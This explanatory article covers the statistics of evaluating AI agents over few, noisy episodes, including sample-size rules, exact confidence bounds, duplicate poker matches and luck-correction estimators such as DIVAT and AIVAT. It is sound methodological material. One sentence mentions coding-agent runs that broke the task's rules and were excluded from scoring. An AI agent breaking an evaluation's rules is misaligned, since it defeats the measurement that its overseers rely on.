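# Telling skill from luck when AI agents are evaluated in few, high-variance episodes

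## Why a few episodes can mislead, and how many are enough

An AI agent is a program that works on a task over many steps, taking an action, observing the result and then taking another. Most current agents consist of a language model with access to tools. Researchers evaluate agents by having them do things like play poker, repair faulty software or attack a test network. One complete run, from start to final score, is called an episode, and the same agent rarely gets the same score twice in the same environment. To find out which of two agents is better, or whether an agent can do something dangerous, researchers therefore have to separate skill from luck. They often have only a handful of episodes to work with, because long ones are slow and expensive.

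Poker researchers ran into the problem early. In *A Tool for the Direct Assessment of Poker Decisions*, Billings and Kan set two simple programs against each other at two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. One program always called and the other always raised. Neither had an edge, so the winnings of both would average zero in the long run. But after 100,000 hands, one was ahead by 0.026 small bets per hand (a small bet is the stake in the early betting rounds), and its lead had grown so steadily that it looked like skill. Billings and Kan grew suspicious, switched to a different random number generator and played another 100,000 hands, which produced a gap of 0.030. The second match included a stretch of 10,000 hands, longer than most poker competitions, in which one program won about 0.25 small bets per hand by luck alone.

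### Where the randomness comes from

In those matches all the luck came from the deck, which is part of the environment. Most agents add randomness of their own. A language model writes by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and sampling one at random from those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how often it picks the less likely tokens. Other players are another source of randomness, and they may change how they play. In a 7,030-hand match against a poker program, the expert Gautam Rao began very aggressively and later switched to a more patient style, so the program faced rather different play in the early and late hands. The grader can also add noise, especially if it is a person or a second language model, which might give the same work different marks on different days.

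Setting the temperature to zero makes the model take the most likely token every time, but in practice this doesn't remove the model's share of the noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks and found that results varied at least as much at temperature zero as at the usual settings. The software that runs the model rounds and batches its calculations differently from one run to the next, and tools and timing can add more variation. Runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens, and then followed different strategies. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) describes the same mechanism in agents that probe network security, where small variations propagate because the agents call the model many times in sequence.

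Setting the temperature to zero can also change what is being measured. One model that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20% at zero. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

### From single scores to an average

An evaluation is meant to estimate an agent's expected score, the average it would reach over infinitely many episodes. The standard deviation, written σ, measures how far single scores scatter around that average. In the match between the two simple programs, each hand leaves a player 7 small bets up or 7 down, apart from the 4% of hands that end in a tie. The expected score is 0, so the squared distance from it is 49 in about 96% of hands and 0 in the rest. The average squared distance, 47.0, is the variance,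 and its square root, 6.86, is the standard deviation. Billings and Kan note that a standard deviation of about 6 small bets per hand is typical in matches between real players.

Averaging over more episodes shrinks the scatter, but slowly. The variances of independent results add up, so the total of n scores has variance nσ². Dividing the total by n to get the average divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimated average and the expected score:

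standard error = σ/√n

After 100,000 hands, the standard error is 6.86/316, or 0.022 small bets per hand. The lead of 0.026 in the first match was only 1.2 standard errors, which luck alone could easily produce.

The average of many independent scores roughly follows the bell-shaped normal curve, whatever the distribution of single scores (the central limit theorem). Because 95% of that curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, the observed average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. About 95% of intervals computed this way contain the expected score. Here the interval runs from −0.017 to 0.068. It includes zero, so the lead is not statistically significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equal players would produce a gap at least this large more than 5% of the time.

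Published comparisons often skip this step. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a table that ranks nine language models by their accuracy on 14,042 exam questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models were not significant after correcting for the 36 possible pairwise comparisons. Without that correction, nine equally good models would yield almost two "significant" differences on average.

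All of this assumes independent episodes, but episodes that share a source tend to succeed or fail together. If each source supplies m episodes and the correlation between episodes from one source is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems. The standard deviation of a model's score across draws was 2.7 percentage points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when each set contained ten variants of each of ten templates. The correlation within a template was about 0.74, so by the formula 100 problems drawn the second way give about as much information as 13 independent ones. Software tasks from one code repository were much less correlated (ρ was around 0.04), but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave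 only about as much information as 26 tasks picked at random.

### How many episodes a comparison takes

Suppose two agents each play n independent episodes, and their scores have the same standard deviation σ. Each average score has variance σ²/n, so the difference between the averages has variance 2σ²/n and standard error σ√(2/n). The observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant.

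It might seem enough to choose n so that the true difference, δ, equals 1.96 standard errors. But the observed difference falls below the true one half the time, and the test would then miss it half the time. The probability of detecting a difference of a given size, if it exists, is the power of the test, and the usual convention asks for 80%. On the normal curve 80% of outcomes lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. So the true difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors:

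δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

Solving for n gives the sample-size rule:

n per agent = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Medical researchers use the same rule to choose the size of clinical trials, as *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) explains. The required number of episodes is proportional to 1/δ², so detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many episodes. In the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, detecting a gain of 2 percentage points takes about 9 runs through their 500 tasks, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 36. If n is fixed, the smallest detectable difference is 2.8σ√(2/n).

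A head-to-head match produces only one series of results, so the factor of 2 drops out. Even so, telling a good poker player from a very good one takes about 700,000 hands under the rule, given a standard deviation of 6. Billings and Kan estimate that the gap between two such players is about 0.02 small bets per hand.

Coding agents are less noisy than poker, but the differences between them can be small too. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and scored each result by the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. Six pairings of agent and model did the task 52 times each. Excluding runs that broke the task's rules, the average scores of the six pairings lay within 0.0095 of each other, while repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. Little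 of this variation between runs came from the scoring, since scoring on a million flights has a standard error of only about 0.0005. Some may have come from the commercial services that hosted the models, whose software and load can change at any time.

When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model, the weaker one came out ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible draws of three runs each. By the rule, telling the agents apart would have taken 39 runs of each on one model and 113 on another. They warn that even these numbers are optimistic, because they picked the widest gaps after seeing the data. An evaluator planning ahead should instead apply the rule to the smallest difference that would change a decision.

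Many agent tests have no graded score, only success or failure. The standard deviation then follows from the success rate p, because a score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p). For two agents with success rates p₁ and p₂ and their midpoint p̄, Hickey and colleagues give

n per agent = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where the first square root describes the noise if the agents were equal and the second the noise if they differ as supposed. Some typical values, at 5% significance and 80% power:

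| Success rates to tell apart | Episodes per agent |
|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 42 |
| 10% and 30% | 62 |
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 50% and 60% | 388 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,565 |

*Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version of the formula. It yields 40 and 385 instead of 42 and 388, which makes no practical difference.

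If two agents have true success rates of 50% and 60%, a comparison with 42 episodes of each has only about 15% power, so the result will most likely be non-significant. *From Controlled to the Wild* rightly warns against reading such a result as evidence that two agents are equal. A significant result would also be misleading, because with 42 episodes each, a difference becomes significant only at about 21 percentage points, at least twice the true gap. This is why significant results from underpowered studies are likely to be exaggerated, as Naqvi and colleagues point out.

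The conventional 80% power may be too low for safety testing. Naqvi and colleagues trace the convention to the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a miss and offered this as a default for behavioural research. In a test of whether a new version of an agent has become more dangerous, a miss may well be the worse mistake. Raising the power to 90% requires about a third more episodes.

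Repeating the same tasks cannot fully replace adding new ones. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts: task noise, which comes from the choice of tasks in the test, and run noise, which appears when the same agent repeats the same tasks. Running every task K times divides the run noise by K but leaves the task noise unchanged. In one of Miller's examples, two models answer the same 198 questions. Collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference between the models from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points, but even infinitely many answers would lower it only to 6.6.

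### Why small counts need exact intervals

The usual 95% interval for a success rate is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of episodes. With one success in ten episodes, it runs from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative rates. With no successes in ten, it shrinks to a single point at 0%, although ten failures don't prove that the agent can never succeed. An agent with a true success rate of 10% will fail all ten episodes in 35% of such tests, so for this agent the "95%" interval misses the true rate at least 35% of the time.

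The formula fails for two reasons. Near 0% and 100%, the distribution of possible counts is lopsided rather than bell-shaped, and the formula estimates the noise in a few results from those same results. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small tests with known success rates and found the normal intervals too optimistic throughout. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

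The exact interval, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, does not use the normal curve. Its upper end is the success rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% probability, and its lower end is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would. For one success in ten, this gives 0.3% to 44.5%. The exact interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time at any sample size, and usually more often, so it is wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval, a better approximation that gives 2% to 40% here, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and gives 2% to 41%.

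Miller recommends the normal approximation for tests with a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it when there are thousands. This advice does not carry over to ten attempts at a difficult task. When the test is for a dangerous ability, the exact interval's guaranteed coverage seems worth the extra width.

### When every episode fails

A record without a single success is common when agents attempt very hard tasks, and here the exact bound takes a simple form. If the true success rate is p, the probability of failing n independent episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate still compatible with the record at one-sided 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

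upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive it for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest, and caution doctors against concluding that a treatment is harmless. For ten episodes the bound is 26%. An agent that has failed ten times out of ten might still succeed about once in every four attempts. (The two-sided exact interval reaches even further, to 31%, since it reserves only 2.5% for the upper side.)

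For larger n, the bound is roughly 3/n, which is 10% after 30 failures and 3% after 100. To see why, take logarithms of the equation to get n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For ten episodes, the approximation gives 30%, which is a little too high.

Evaluators can also use the formula to plan how many trials to run. Carter and Woolson use it to show that if seven patients received a modified cancer treatment and none lost hearing, that would be enough to conclude with 90% confidence that the risk of hearing loss was below the known rate of 31%. Ruling out a success rate of 1% or higher at 95% confidence takes 299 failures in a row.

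### Getting by with fewer episodes

The most direct remedy is to run more episodes, but this soon becomes expensive because detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many episodes. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models revised the program that controls them and were tested on interactive puzzle games. With 27 independent series of revisions, the smallest average change the experiment could detect at 80% power was about 6.4 points. Evaluating every version ten times instead of once would have added about $145,000. Even unlimited repeats would have lowered the smallest detectable change to 5.9 points under one assumption about the run noise, and to 2.1 under another.

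Evaluators can also reduce the variance of each episode. They can give both agents the same cards or tasks, so that shared luck cancels, or subtract the effect of a measurable source of luck whose average is known, a technique called a control variate. The number of episodes needed is proportional to the variance, so cutting the variance to a quarter cuts the number of episodes to a quarter.

The third is to stop as soon as the evidence allows. A large difference becomes clear early, so a plan with a fixed number of episodes wastes the rest. But an evaluator who runs an ordinary significance test after every episode, and stops at the first significant result, will find differences between equal agents far more often than 5% of the time. Early stopping therefore needs tests designed for repeated checks.

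## Poker matches with the same cards dealt twice

Evaluators can reduce the noise in each episode by giving both sides the same luck. In duplicate bridge, several tables play the same deals. Each North–South pair plays every deal once, and its score is compared only with those of the other North–South pairs, who held the same cards. Zinkevich, Bowling and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Unbiased Estimators for Evaluating Agent Performance*, use this scheme as their example of how card players remove luck from a comparison. In matches between humans and poker programs, two humans form a team and play the program in separate rooms. Both rooms use the same deals with the hands swapped, so the program plays one human with the cards that the other human holds against it.

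### The game and its units

The best-known of these matches were games of heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas hold'em. Before each hand, one player puts a small blind of 50 chips into the pot and the other a big blind of 100. Both receive two private cards, then bet. The dealer turns up three shared cards, then a fourth, then a fifth, with another round of betting after each step. On each turn a player can fold and give up the pot, call by matching the opponent's bet, or raise. Unlike in the limit game, a player can raise by any amount up to a full stack, which was 20,000 chips at the start of each hand in the matches described here. If nobody folds, the best five-card hand wins the pot.

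Poker players measure win rates in big blinds per 100 hands, while researchers often use thousandths of a big blind per hand. One big blind per 100 hands equals 10 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

No-limit poker results are very noisy. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on correcting poker results for luck, reports a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds per hand in a match between two programs. In early 2015 the professional Dong Kim beat another expert by 13.87 big blinds per 100 hands in a 15,000-hand challenge. At that standard deviation, the standard error over 15,000 hands is 10.6 big blinds per 100 hands, so even Kim's margin could easily have been luck.

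### How much shared cards can save

Suppose agents A and B play the same deals against the same opponent. Each one's score on a deal has variance σ², and ρ is the correlation between the two scores. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which here is ρσ²:

variance of the difference = σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

With separate deals, ρ is zero, so the variance of the difference in scores is the 2σ² used in the sample-size rule. Sharing the deals multiplies the required number of episodes by 1 − ρ, so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it to a quarter. The same formula applies when coding agents attempt the same tasks.

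In a human-machine match, the humans as a team play both seats of every deal. If r is the correlation between their results in the two seats, the average of the two results has

variance = (σ² + σ² + 2rσ²)/4 = σ²(1 + r)/2

Averaging two hands with unrelated cards would give a variance of σ²/2, so the design multiplies the required number of hands by 1 + r. When one teammate is dealt strong cards, the opposing program gets the same cards at the other table, so r is negative. In *The Baseline Approach to Agent Evaluation*, Davidson (2014) classifies this as an antithetic variate, a technique that averages results that tend to err in opposite directions. The factor 1 + r is also the design effect for two episodes from one source, but here the correlation is negative, so the two hands provide more information than two independent ones. Chess testers rely on the same effect when they have two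 engines play each opening from both sides.

*My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (Ganzfried, 2015) gives an example of one deal played twice. One human holds two aces against the program's two kings and wins $5,000. The teammate holds the kings against the program's aces and loses $10,000. The team's average is (5,000 − 10,000)/2, or −$2,500 per hand. The two results lie $7,500 above and below this average, and that $7,500 is roughly what the better cards were worth. Averaging the two hands cancels the advantage of the better cards, so the team's loss reflects the program winning more with the aces than the human did.

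### What is left over

If the same player sat in both seats and never randomized, the second hand would exactly mirror the first, so r would be −1 and no noise would remain. Some noise remains in real matches for two reasons.

Different players eventually make different decisions with the same cards. As Billings and Kan point out, once one player folds where the other continued, the later cards affect only one of the two hands, so the luck in those cards no longer cancels. The players' own randomness doesn't cancel either. Good poker requires unpredictable bluffing, so a program may bluff at one table and not at the other in identical situations.

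How much duplicate play reduces variance therefore depends on the game and the players. Billings and Kan had two limit programs play 400,000 deals and then play them again with the seats reversed. The stronger program won 0.104 small bets per hand with one set of cards and 0.120 with the other. Averaging the two results of each deal lowered the standard deviation from 4.75 to 1.64 small bets, an 8.4-fold cut in variance. Averaging two unrelated hands would have halved the variance anyway, so the gain per hand played is about 4.2-fold, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.76 between the two results of a deal.

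The savings are smaller in no-limit. *Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) analysed 180,000 hands from each pairing of seven programs in a 2011 competition, and two matches in which a pair of professionals faced a program. The table converts the paper's standard errors into the number of hands needed for the same precision, as a percentage of the number needed with separate deals.

| Matches | Change in standard error | Hands needed |
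|---|---|---|
| Limit, two programs | −51% | 24% |
| No-limit, 21 pairings of programs | −2% to −33% (median −9%) | 45% to 96% (median 82%) |
| No-limit, two human teams against a program | −24% and −25% | 57% and 56% |
| Three-player limit, nine programs | −40% to +40% | 37% to 197% |

The difference probably arises because a single unusual bet in no-limit changes the stakes for the rest of the hand, so play diverges further.

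With three players, duplicate play made the estimate worse for five of the nine programs. A full rotation takes six hands per deal, so the design effect is 1 + 5r, where r is the average correlation between a program's results on the same deal. If r is 0.2, the standard error rises by about 40%. Davidson and colleagues suggest that averaging over the full rotation may not be the best way to combine the hands.

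### Polaris, 2007 and 2008

Polaris, a limit program from the University of Alberta, faced the professionals Phil Laak and Ali Eslami in Vancouver in July 2007. They played four sessions of 500 deals, with a small bet of $10. Laak finished $2,670 ahead and Eslami $2,275 behind, so the humans won by $395. The university's *The First Man-Machine Poker Championship* reports no statistically significant difference over the 3,990 hands that counted. The university noted after the match that one or two hands could account for a margin this small, if Polaris folded where the human with the same cards played on.

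The standard deviation from the two limit programs, 1.64 small bets per deal, gives a rough idea of what such a match could detect. Over 1,995 deals, the standard error would be 0.037 small bets per hand, and the humans led by only 0.010. An edge would have to be about 0.10 small bets per hand, five times the gap between a good player and a very good one, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Humans probably play less consistently than those programs did, which would make the match even less sensitive.

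The 2008 rematch had six sessions and a small bet of $1,000. *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) reports that an improved Polaris won three sessions, lost two and drew one. In the third of the four sessions in Las Vegas, Mark Newhouse won $251,500 while his teammate IJay Palansky lost $307,500 with the opposite cards. Their combined result was a loss of $56,000, or 0.056 small bets per hand, so either result alone would have been badly misleading.

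The organisers called a session a draw unless the margin exceeded 25 small bets, a threshold set by convention rather than by a significance test. With the same standard deviation as before, the total over 500 duplicate deals typically differs from its expected value by about 73 small bets, so two equally good sides would exceed the threshold in almost three-quarters of sessions. The humans won one of the earlier remote sessions by $25,500, which was $500 above the threshold (University of Alberta, 2008). Polaris's total lead over the four Las Vegas sessions was $100,500, or 0.025 small bets per hand. This is only about 0.7 standard errors, so the record of three wins to two is weak evidence of which side was better.

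### Claudico and Libratus

In 2015, Carnegie Mellon University's program Claudico played four leading no-limit specialists at a casino in Pittsburgh. Doug Polk and Jason Les played opposite sides of the same deals, as did Dong Kim and Bjorn Li, with one player from each pair in each of two rooms. After 20,000 hands each, the humans were ahead by a combined 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. Ganzfried, one of Claudico's creators, calls this a relatively decisive win and reports that it was significant at the 90% level but not at 95%, without giving the calculation. Burch and colleagues describe the result as only on the edge of significance, even though professionals consider such a margin huge.

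Carnegie Mellon's next program, Libratus, played 120,000 hands over 20 days in January 2017, again against two pairs of professionals. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands. Brown and Sandholm (2017), who built the program, also removed some luck within hands. When both players had committed all their chips before the last card, the organisers divided the pot according to the average result over all possible remaining cards instead of dealing them once.

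Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, the probability that two equal sides would produce so large a margin. They computed it as if all hands were independent and came from one fixed distribution. Taken literally, this ignores the pairing of hands and so overstates the noise, because luck partly cancels between the two hands of a deal. To get the full benefit of a duplicate design, the analyst has to average the two results of each deal and then treat the deals as the independent units.

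The assumption of a fixed distribution is harder to defend. The humans studied the day's hands every evening and coordinated their search for weaknesses, while Libratus computed responses overnight to bet sizes they had used. Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that both sides adapted, and give the confidence figures mainly to show how variable the game is. The match measured an average over 20 days of changing play, which is not quite the expected score of one fixed agent against another. Still, the margin was about 3.7 standard errors, so it would remain significant at the 5% level unless the true standard error were nearly twice the calculated one.

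We can also use the p-value to see why the Claudico match was inconclusive. A margin of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands at 3.7 standard errors implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands. With the same variance, the standard error for a match of 80,000 hands would be 4.8. That puts Claudico's loss of 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands at 1.9 standard errors, consistent with Ganzfried's account. A match of that length has 80% power only if the edge is at least about 13.6 big blinds per 100 hands. Detecting an edge of 9.16 with the same power would take about 175,000 hands, which would be expensive even without humans. *AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) cites a cost of $0.07 to $0.30 per hand for language models playing poker, or between $12,000 and $52,000 for 175,000 hands.

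### The trouble with a second human

A program can play a deal, have its memory wiped and play the same deal from the other seat. A human would recognize the cards, so a second human has to play the other seat, and the two must not exchange information during play. In the Libratus match, only one member of each pair could play in public, and the other sat in an isolated room, because spectators could otherwise have revealed which cards were coming. A mistake at one table can also make the result at the other unusable. When Laak accidentally folded a hand in 2007, the organisers had to discard the deal at both tables.

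More players make the logistics much worse because the number of seating orders grows factorially, reaching 720 with six players. Davidson and colleagues report that the International Federation of Poker once held a six-player duplicate contest with just six players per team and still had to prepare 432 decks for 72 deals at six tables. When someone at one table turned over a card too early, the hand no longer counted at any table.

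A duplicate score also describes the team rather than either player. In one of the two human matches that Davidson and colleagues analysed, each professional played 1,000 hands. One won 40 thousandths of a big blind per hand and the other lost 1,598. Duplicate scoring gives only their average, a loss of 779. Comparing the teammates with each other doesn't help, because they held opposite cards, which makes the difference between their results noisier. That difference was 1,638, with a 95% interval of about ±1,980 based on the published errors. The match therefore doesn't establish that one was better than the other, although Davidson and colleagues conclude that it does.

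### Replacing the second human with a program

The baseline method of Davidson and colleagues estimates the luck of the cards without a second human. After the match, a control program plays both seats of every recorded deal against itself. Its result in the human's seat, Y, indicates how good the human's cards were. Because the control program may randomize, Davidson and colleagues had it play each deal 50 times and used the average. They then subtracted a multiple of Y from the human's actual result X:

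corrected result = X − cY

This makes Y a control variate. Its average is known without any measurement, because one side's gain is the other's loss and each player is equally likely to get either set of cards. The control program's expected result against itself is therefore zero, so for any fixed c the subtraction leaves the human's expected score unchanged. The best choice of c is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of Y, which gives

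variance = σ²(1 − ρ²)

where ρ is now the correlation between the human's results and the control program's. In practice the analyst estimates c from the match itself, which adds a small bias that disappears as the number of hands grows.

For the four individual results in the two human matches, the method cut the standard error by 18 to 35%. An 18% cut requires a correlation of about 0.57, so the control program needn't play much like the human to be useful. For the teams, the baseline method cut the standard error about as much as duplicate scoring in one match (25% against 24%) and less in the other (18% against 25%). The team lost one match by 779 thousandths, with an uncorrected 95% interval of ±826. Either method narrowed the interval enough to make the loss statistically significant.

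In matches between no-limit programs, the baseline method reduced the error by at most 19%, usually slightly less than duplicate play did. In three-player limit poker it did better than duplicate play for all nine programs, reducing the error by 22 to 50%, while duplicate play often increased it. The choice of control program made little difference in most of the no-limit matches, but it mattered in a simulated advertising auction that Davidson and colleagues also tried, where one agent's error fell by 10% with one control program and by 53% with another.

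The method requires a record of the random events, a program that can replay them and a control score with a known average. In poker, that average follows from the symmetry of the game. A software task has no opposing seat, so an evaluator would have to estimate the control agent's average from many additional runs. Even in poker, the correction covers only the luck that the control program encounters when it plays the deal its own way. If the human folds early in a hand that the control program plays to the end, the control score includes luck from later cards that never affected the human's result.

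## Correcting poker results for luck

The baseline method misses some luck whenever the human and the control program play the same cards differently. A more precise correction follows each hand as the players played it and measures the luck in every card. Poker researchers developed it in stages between 2006 and 2017. The final version, the action-informed value assessment tool (AIVAT), also removes the luck in a program's randomized choices.

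### How much a control variate saves

The baseline method uses a control program's result as its control variate. The same correction works with any quantity w whose average, E[w], the evaluator already knows, such as a measure of how good the cards were or, in other settings, the result of a simulated rerun. If v is the result of the episode, then

corrected score = v − c(w − E[w])

The variance of this score is

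variance = Var(v) + c²Var(w) − 2c Cov(v, w)

The second term is the noise that w adds, and the third is the noise that v and w share, which cancels. The derivative with respect to c is 2c Var(w) − 2 Cov(v, w). Setting it to zero gives the best c, Cov(v, w)/Var(w), which leaves a variance of Var(v) − Cov(v, w)²/Var(w). The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, so the remaining variance equals (1 − ρ²)Var(v), as in the baseline method.

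A correlation of 0.5 leaves 75% of the variance, so the evaluation needs a quarter fewer episodes. A correlation of 0.95 leaves 9.75%, which reduces the number of episodes by about nine tenths. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the remaining variance almost fivefold, so small improvements to an already good control variate help a lot. Using a coefficient c between zero and twice its best value lowers the variance, but using a larger one raises it.

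In blackjack, one control variate can remove nearly all the luck. David Wolfe compared each player's result with what a fixed strategy, whose expected winnings were known, would have won on the same hand. White and Bowling report in *Learning a Value Analysis Tool For Agent Evaluation* that this could reduce the standard deviation 50-fold, making one hand as informative as 2,500 without the correction. In poker, nobody can say for certain what another strategy would have won against the same opponent, because the opponent makes their own decisions instead of following fixed rules as a blackjack dealer does.

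### Luck and skill within a hand

Poker researchers instead use a value function, which estimates what a player can expect to win from any given point in a hand. The value changes whenever the dealer turns up a card and whenever a player acts. White and Bowling call the total change from the cards luck, the total change from the actions skill, and the value at the start of the hand position. At the end of the hand the value is simply the result, v, so everything adds up:

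v = position + luck + skill

Subtracting the luck leaves a score that depends only on decisions. This is the control-variate formula with w equal to luck and c equal to 1. The subtraction doesn't change the expected score if the luck averages zero.

Billings and Kan built the first tool of this kind for two-player limit poker. They had earlier tried comparing each decision with the best choice for someone who could see all the cards. That standard was unrealistic because it penalized a sensible bet whenever the opponent held a better hand. It also made cautious players look better than they were, because they fold earlier and less often reach the last betting round, where such "mistakes" are most common.

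Their replacement, DIVAT (Darse Billings's Ignorant Value Assessment Tool), compares the players' betting with that of a reference strategy, which bets in proportion to the strength of its cards and never bluffs. How often it folds depends on the size of the pot. If the pot holds 8 small bets before the last round and the opponent bets 2, it folds roughly the weakest 2/(8 + 2), or 20%, of hands. The strategy would do poorly against a real opponent, who could infer its cards from its bets, but it works as a baseline because it applies equally to both players.

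In one example, Alfred holds the ace and king of clubs and Betty the seven and six of hearts. Alfred's chance of winning if both stay in is 60% at first, 76% after three shared cards and 91% after four. Then the last card completes a straight for Betty, and Alfred loses 11 small bets. DIVAT nevertheless rates Alfred's play as better by 1.46 small bets:

- Each player put in one more bet than the reference strategy would have before the shared cards came. Alfred was the favourite, so this was worth 0.21 to him.
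- Alfred checked a strong hand after the first three shared cards, and raised when Betty bet. The additional money was worth 0.53.
- Betty called after the fourth card, where the reference strategy would have folded. This cost her 0.73.
- Both players bet the last round as the reference strategy would have, so neither gained or lost anything.

A more careful version, which also plays out the later betting rounds, estimates Alfred's advantage at 1.19. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that this version is unbiased.

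In the two matches between the program that always calls and the one that always raises, DIVAT shrank the misleading leads to 0.0009 and 0.0010 small bets per hand and cut the variance by a factor of 5.5. Zinkevich and colleagues also analysed 10,000 hands in which an expert used a fixed strategy known to beat a program. DIVAT reduced the standard deviation from 5.5 to 2.0 small bets per hand, which cut the number of hands needed by a factor of 7.2. Showing at 95% confidence that the expert was better took about 800 hands using the winnings alone and about 100 using the corrected results.

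### Why any value function gives an unbiased score

DIVAT's value function took expert knowledge to design and applies only to two-player limit poker. MIVAT, the method of White and Bowling, accepts any value function. For each chance event, it adds the following correction to the result:

correction = average value over all the cards that could have come − value after the card that did come

If the card was a lucky one, its value is above the average and the correction is negative.

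The proof that this leaves the expected score unchanged is short. Let p(e) be the probability of card e, which follows from the rules of the game, and V(e) the value after it. The average over all possible cards is A = Σ p(e)V(e). The correction is A − V(e) with probability p(e), so its own average is

Σ p(e)[A − V(e)] = A − Σ p(e)V(e) = A − A = 0

This holds at every point in the hand, however the players got there. Their decisions affect how often each situation comes up, but the correction averages zero in each one. The proof doesn't require V to be accurate, so a poor value function makes the result less precise but doesn't favour either player.

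The proof requires the evaluator to choose V before seeing the cards. If V depends on which cards came, A and V(e) no longer cancel. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) shows that an evaluator who tunes V on the hands under study can reach almost any conclusion.

Zinkevich and colleagues also proved that every unbiased correction can be written in this form with some value function, and that using the true expected values gives the lowest variance. Finding a better correction therefore means finding a better value function.

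White and Bowling learned their value function from past hands. They described each situation by a few numbers, such as each player's chance of winning multiplied by the size of the pot, and computed the weights on these numbers that minimized the variance of the corrected results. For the two-player games, they fitted the weights to 450,000 hands and tested them on 50,000 others. In limit poker between a program and humans, the correction reduced the standard deviation from 5.67 to 2.39 small bets per hand, almost as low as DIVAT's 2.24. Adding DIVAT's value to the inputs and fitting the weights to hands from the same kind of match reduced it to 2.17.

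The gains were smaller in games for which nobody had designed a value function. The standard deviation fell by 23% in two-player no-limit and by 18% in six-player limit, so the same precision takes 41% and 33% fewer hands. White and Bowling suspect that their inputs were too crude. The no-limit inputs described the cards and the pot but not the betting, and the six-player inputs left out the players' positions.

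### Averaging over cards the player could have held

Another technique starts from the fact that a poker program's strategy is usually available for inspection. After a hand, an evaluator can therefore work out how likely the program was to make the same bets with any other private cards. The opponent couldn't see those cards and so would have acted in exactly the same way. Bowling, Johanson and colleagues (2008), in *Strategy Evaluation in Extensive Games with Importance Sampling*, use this to replace the result of a hand with an average over all the private cards that the program could have held:

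averaged result = Σ r(h)v(h) / Σ r(h)

Here h is a hand of private cards the program could have held, v(h) is the result it would have had with that hand, and r(h) is the probability that it receives the hand and then makes the observed bets. These alternative hands are called imaginary observations. Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that poker players know the idea as evaluating a range, the set of hands a player might hold.

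The evaluator doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy. The full probability of each imaginary hand includes the probability of the opponent's actions, but this factor is the same for every h, so it cancels from the fraction. The average is unbiased because these hands form a group, and the evaluator records the group's average whichever hand occurs. Replacing each result with its group average leaves the overall average unchanged and removes the variation within the group.

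An evaluator can also add imaginary endings, such as the program folding to a bet that it actually called. Bowling and colleagues tested these ideas on a million hands of limit poker between two programs. The last column shows how many uncorrected hands give as much information as one corrected hand.

| Method | Standard deviation (small bets per hand) | Worth in uncorrected hands |
|---|---|---|
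| Winnings only | 5.10 | 1 |
| Imaginary folds | 5.13 | 1.0 |
| Imaginary private cards | 4.21 | 1.5 |
| DIVAT | 1.94 | 7.0 |
| Simplified DIVAT | 2.89 | 3.1 |
| Simplified DIVAT with imaginary cards | 2.15 | 5.7 |
| Simplified DIVAT with imaginary cards and folds | 1.78 | 8.2 |

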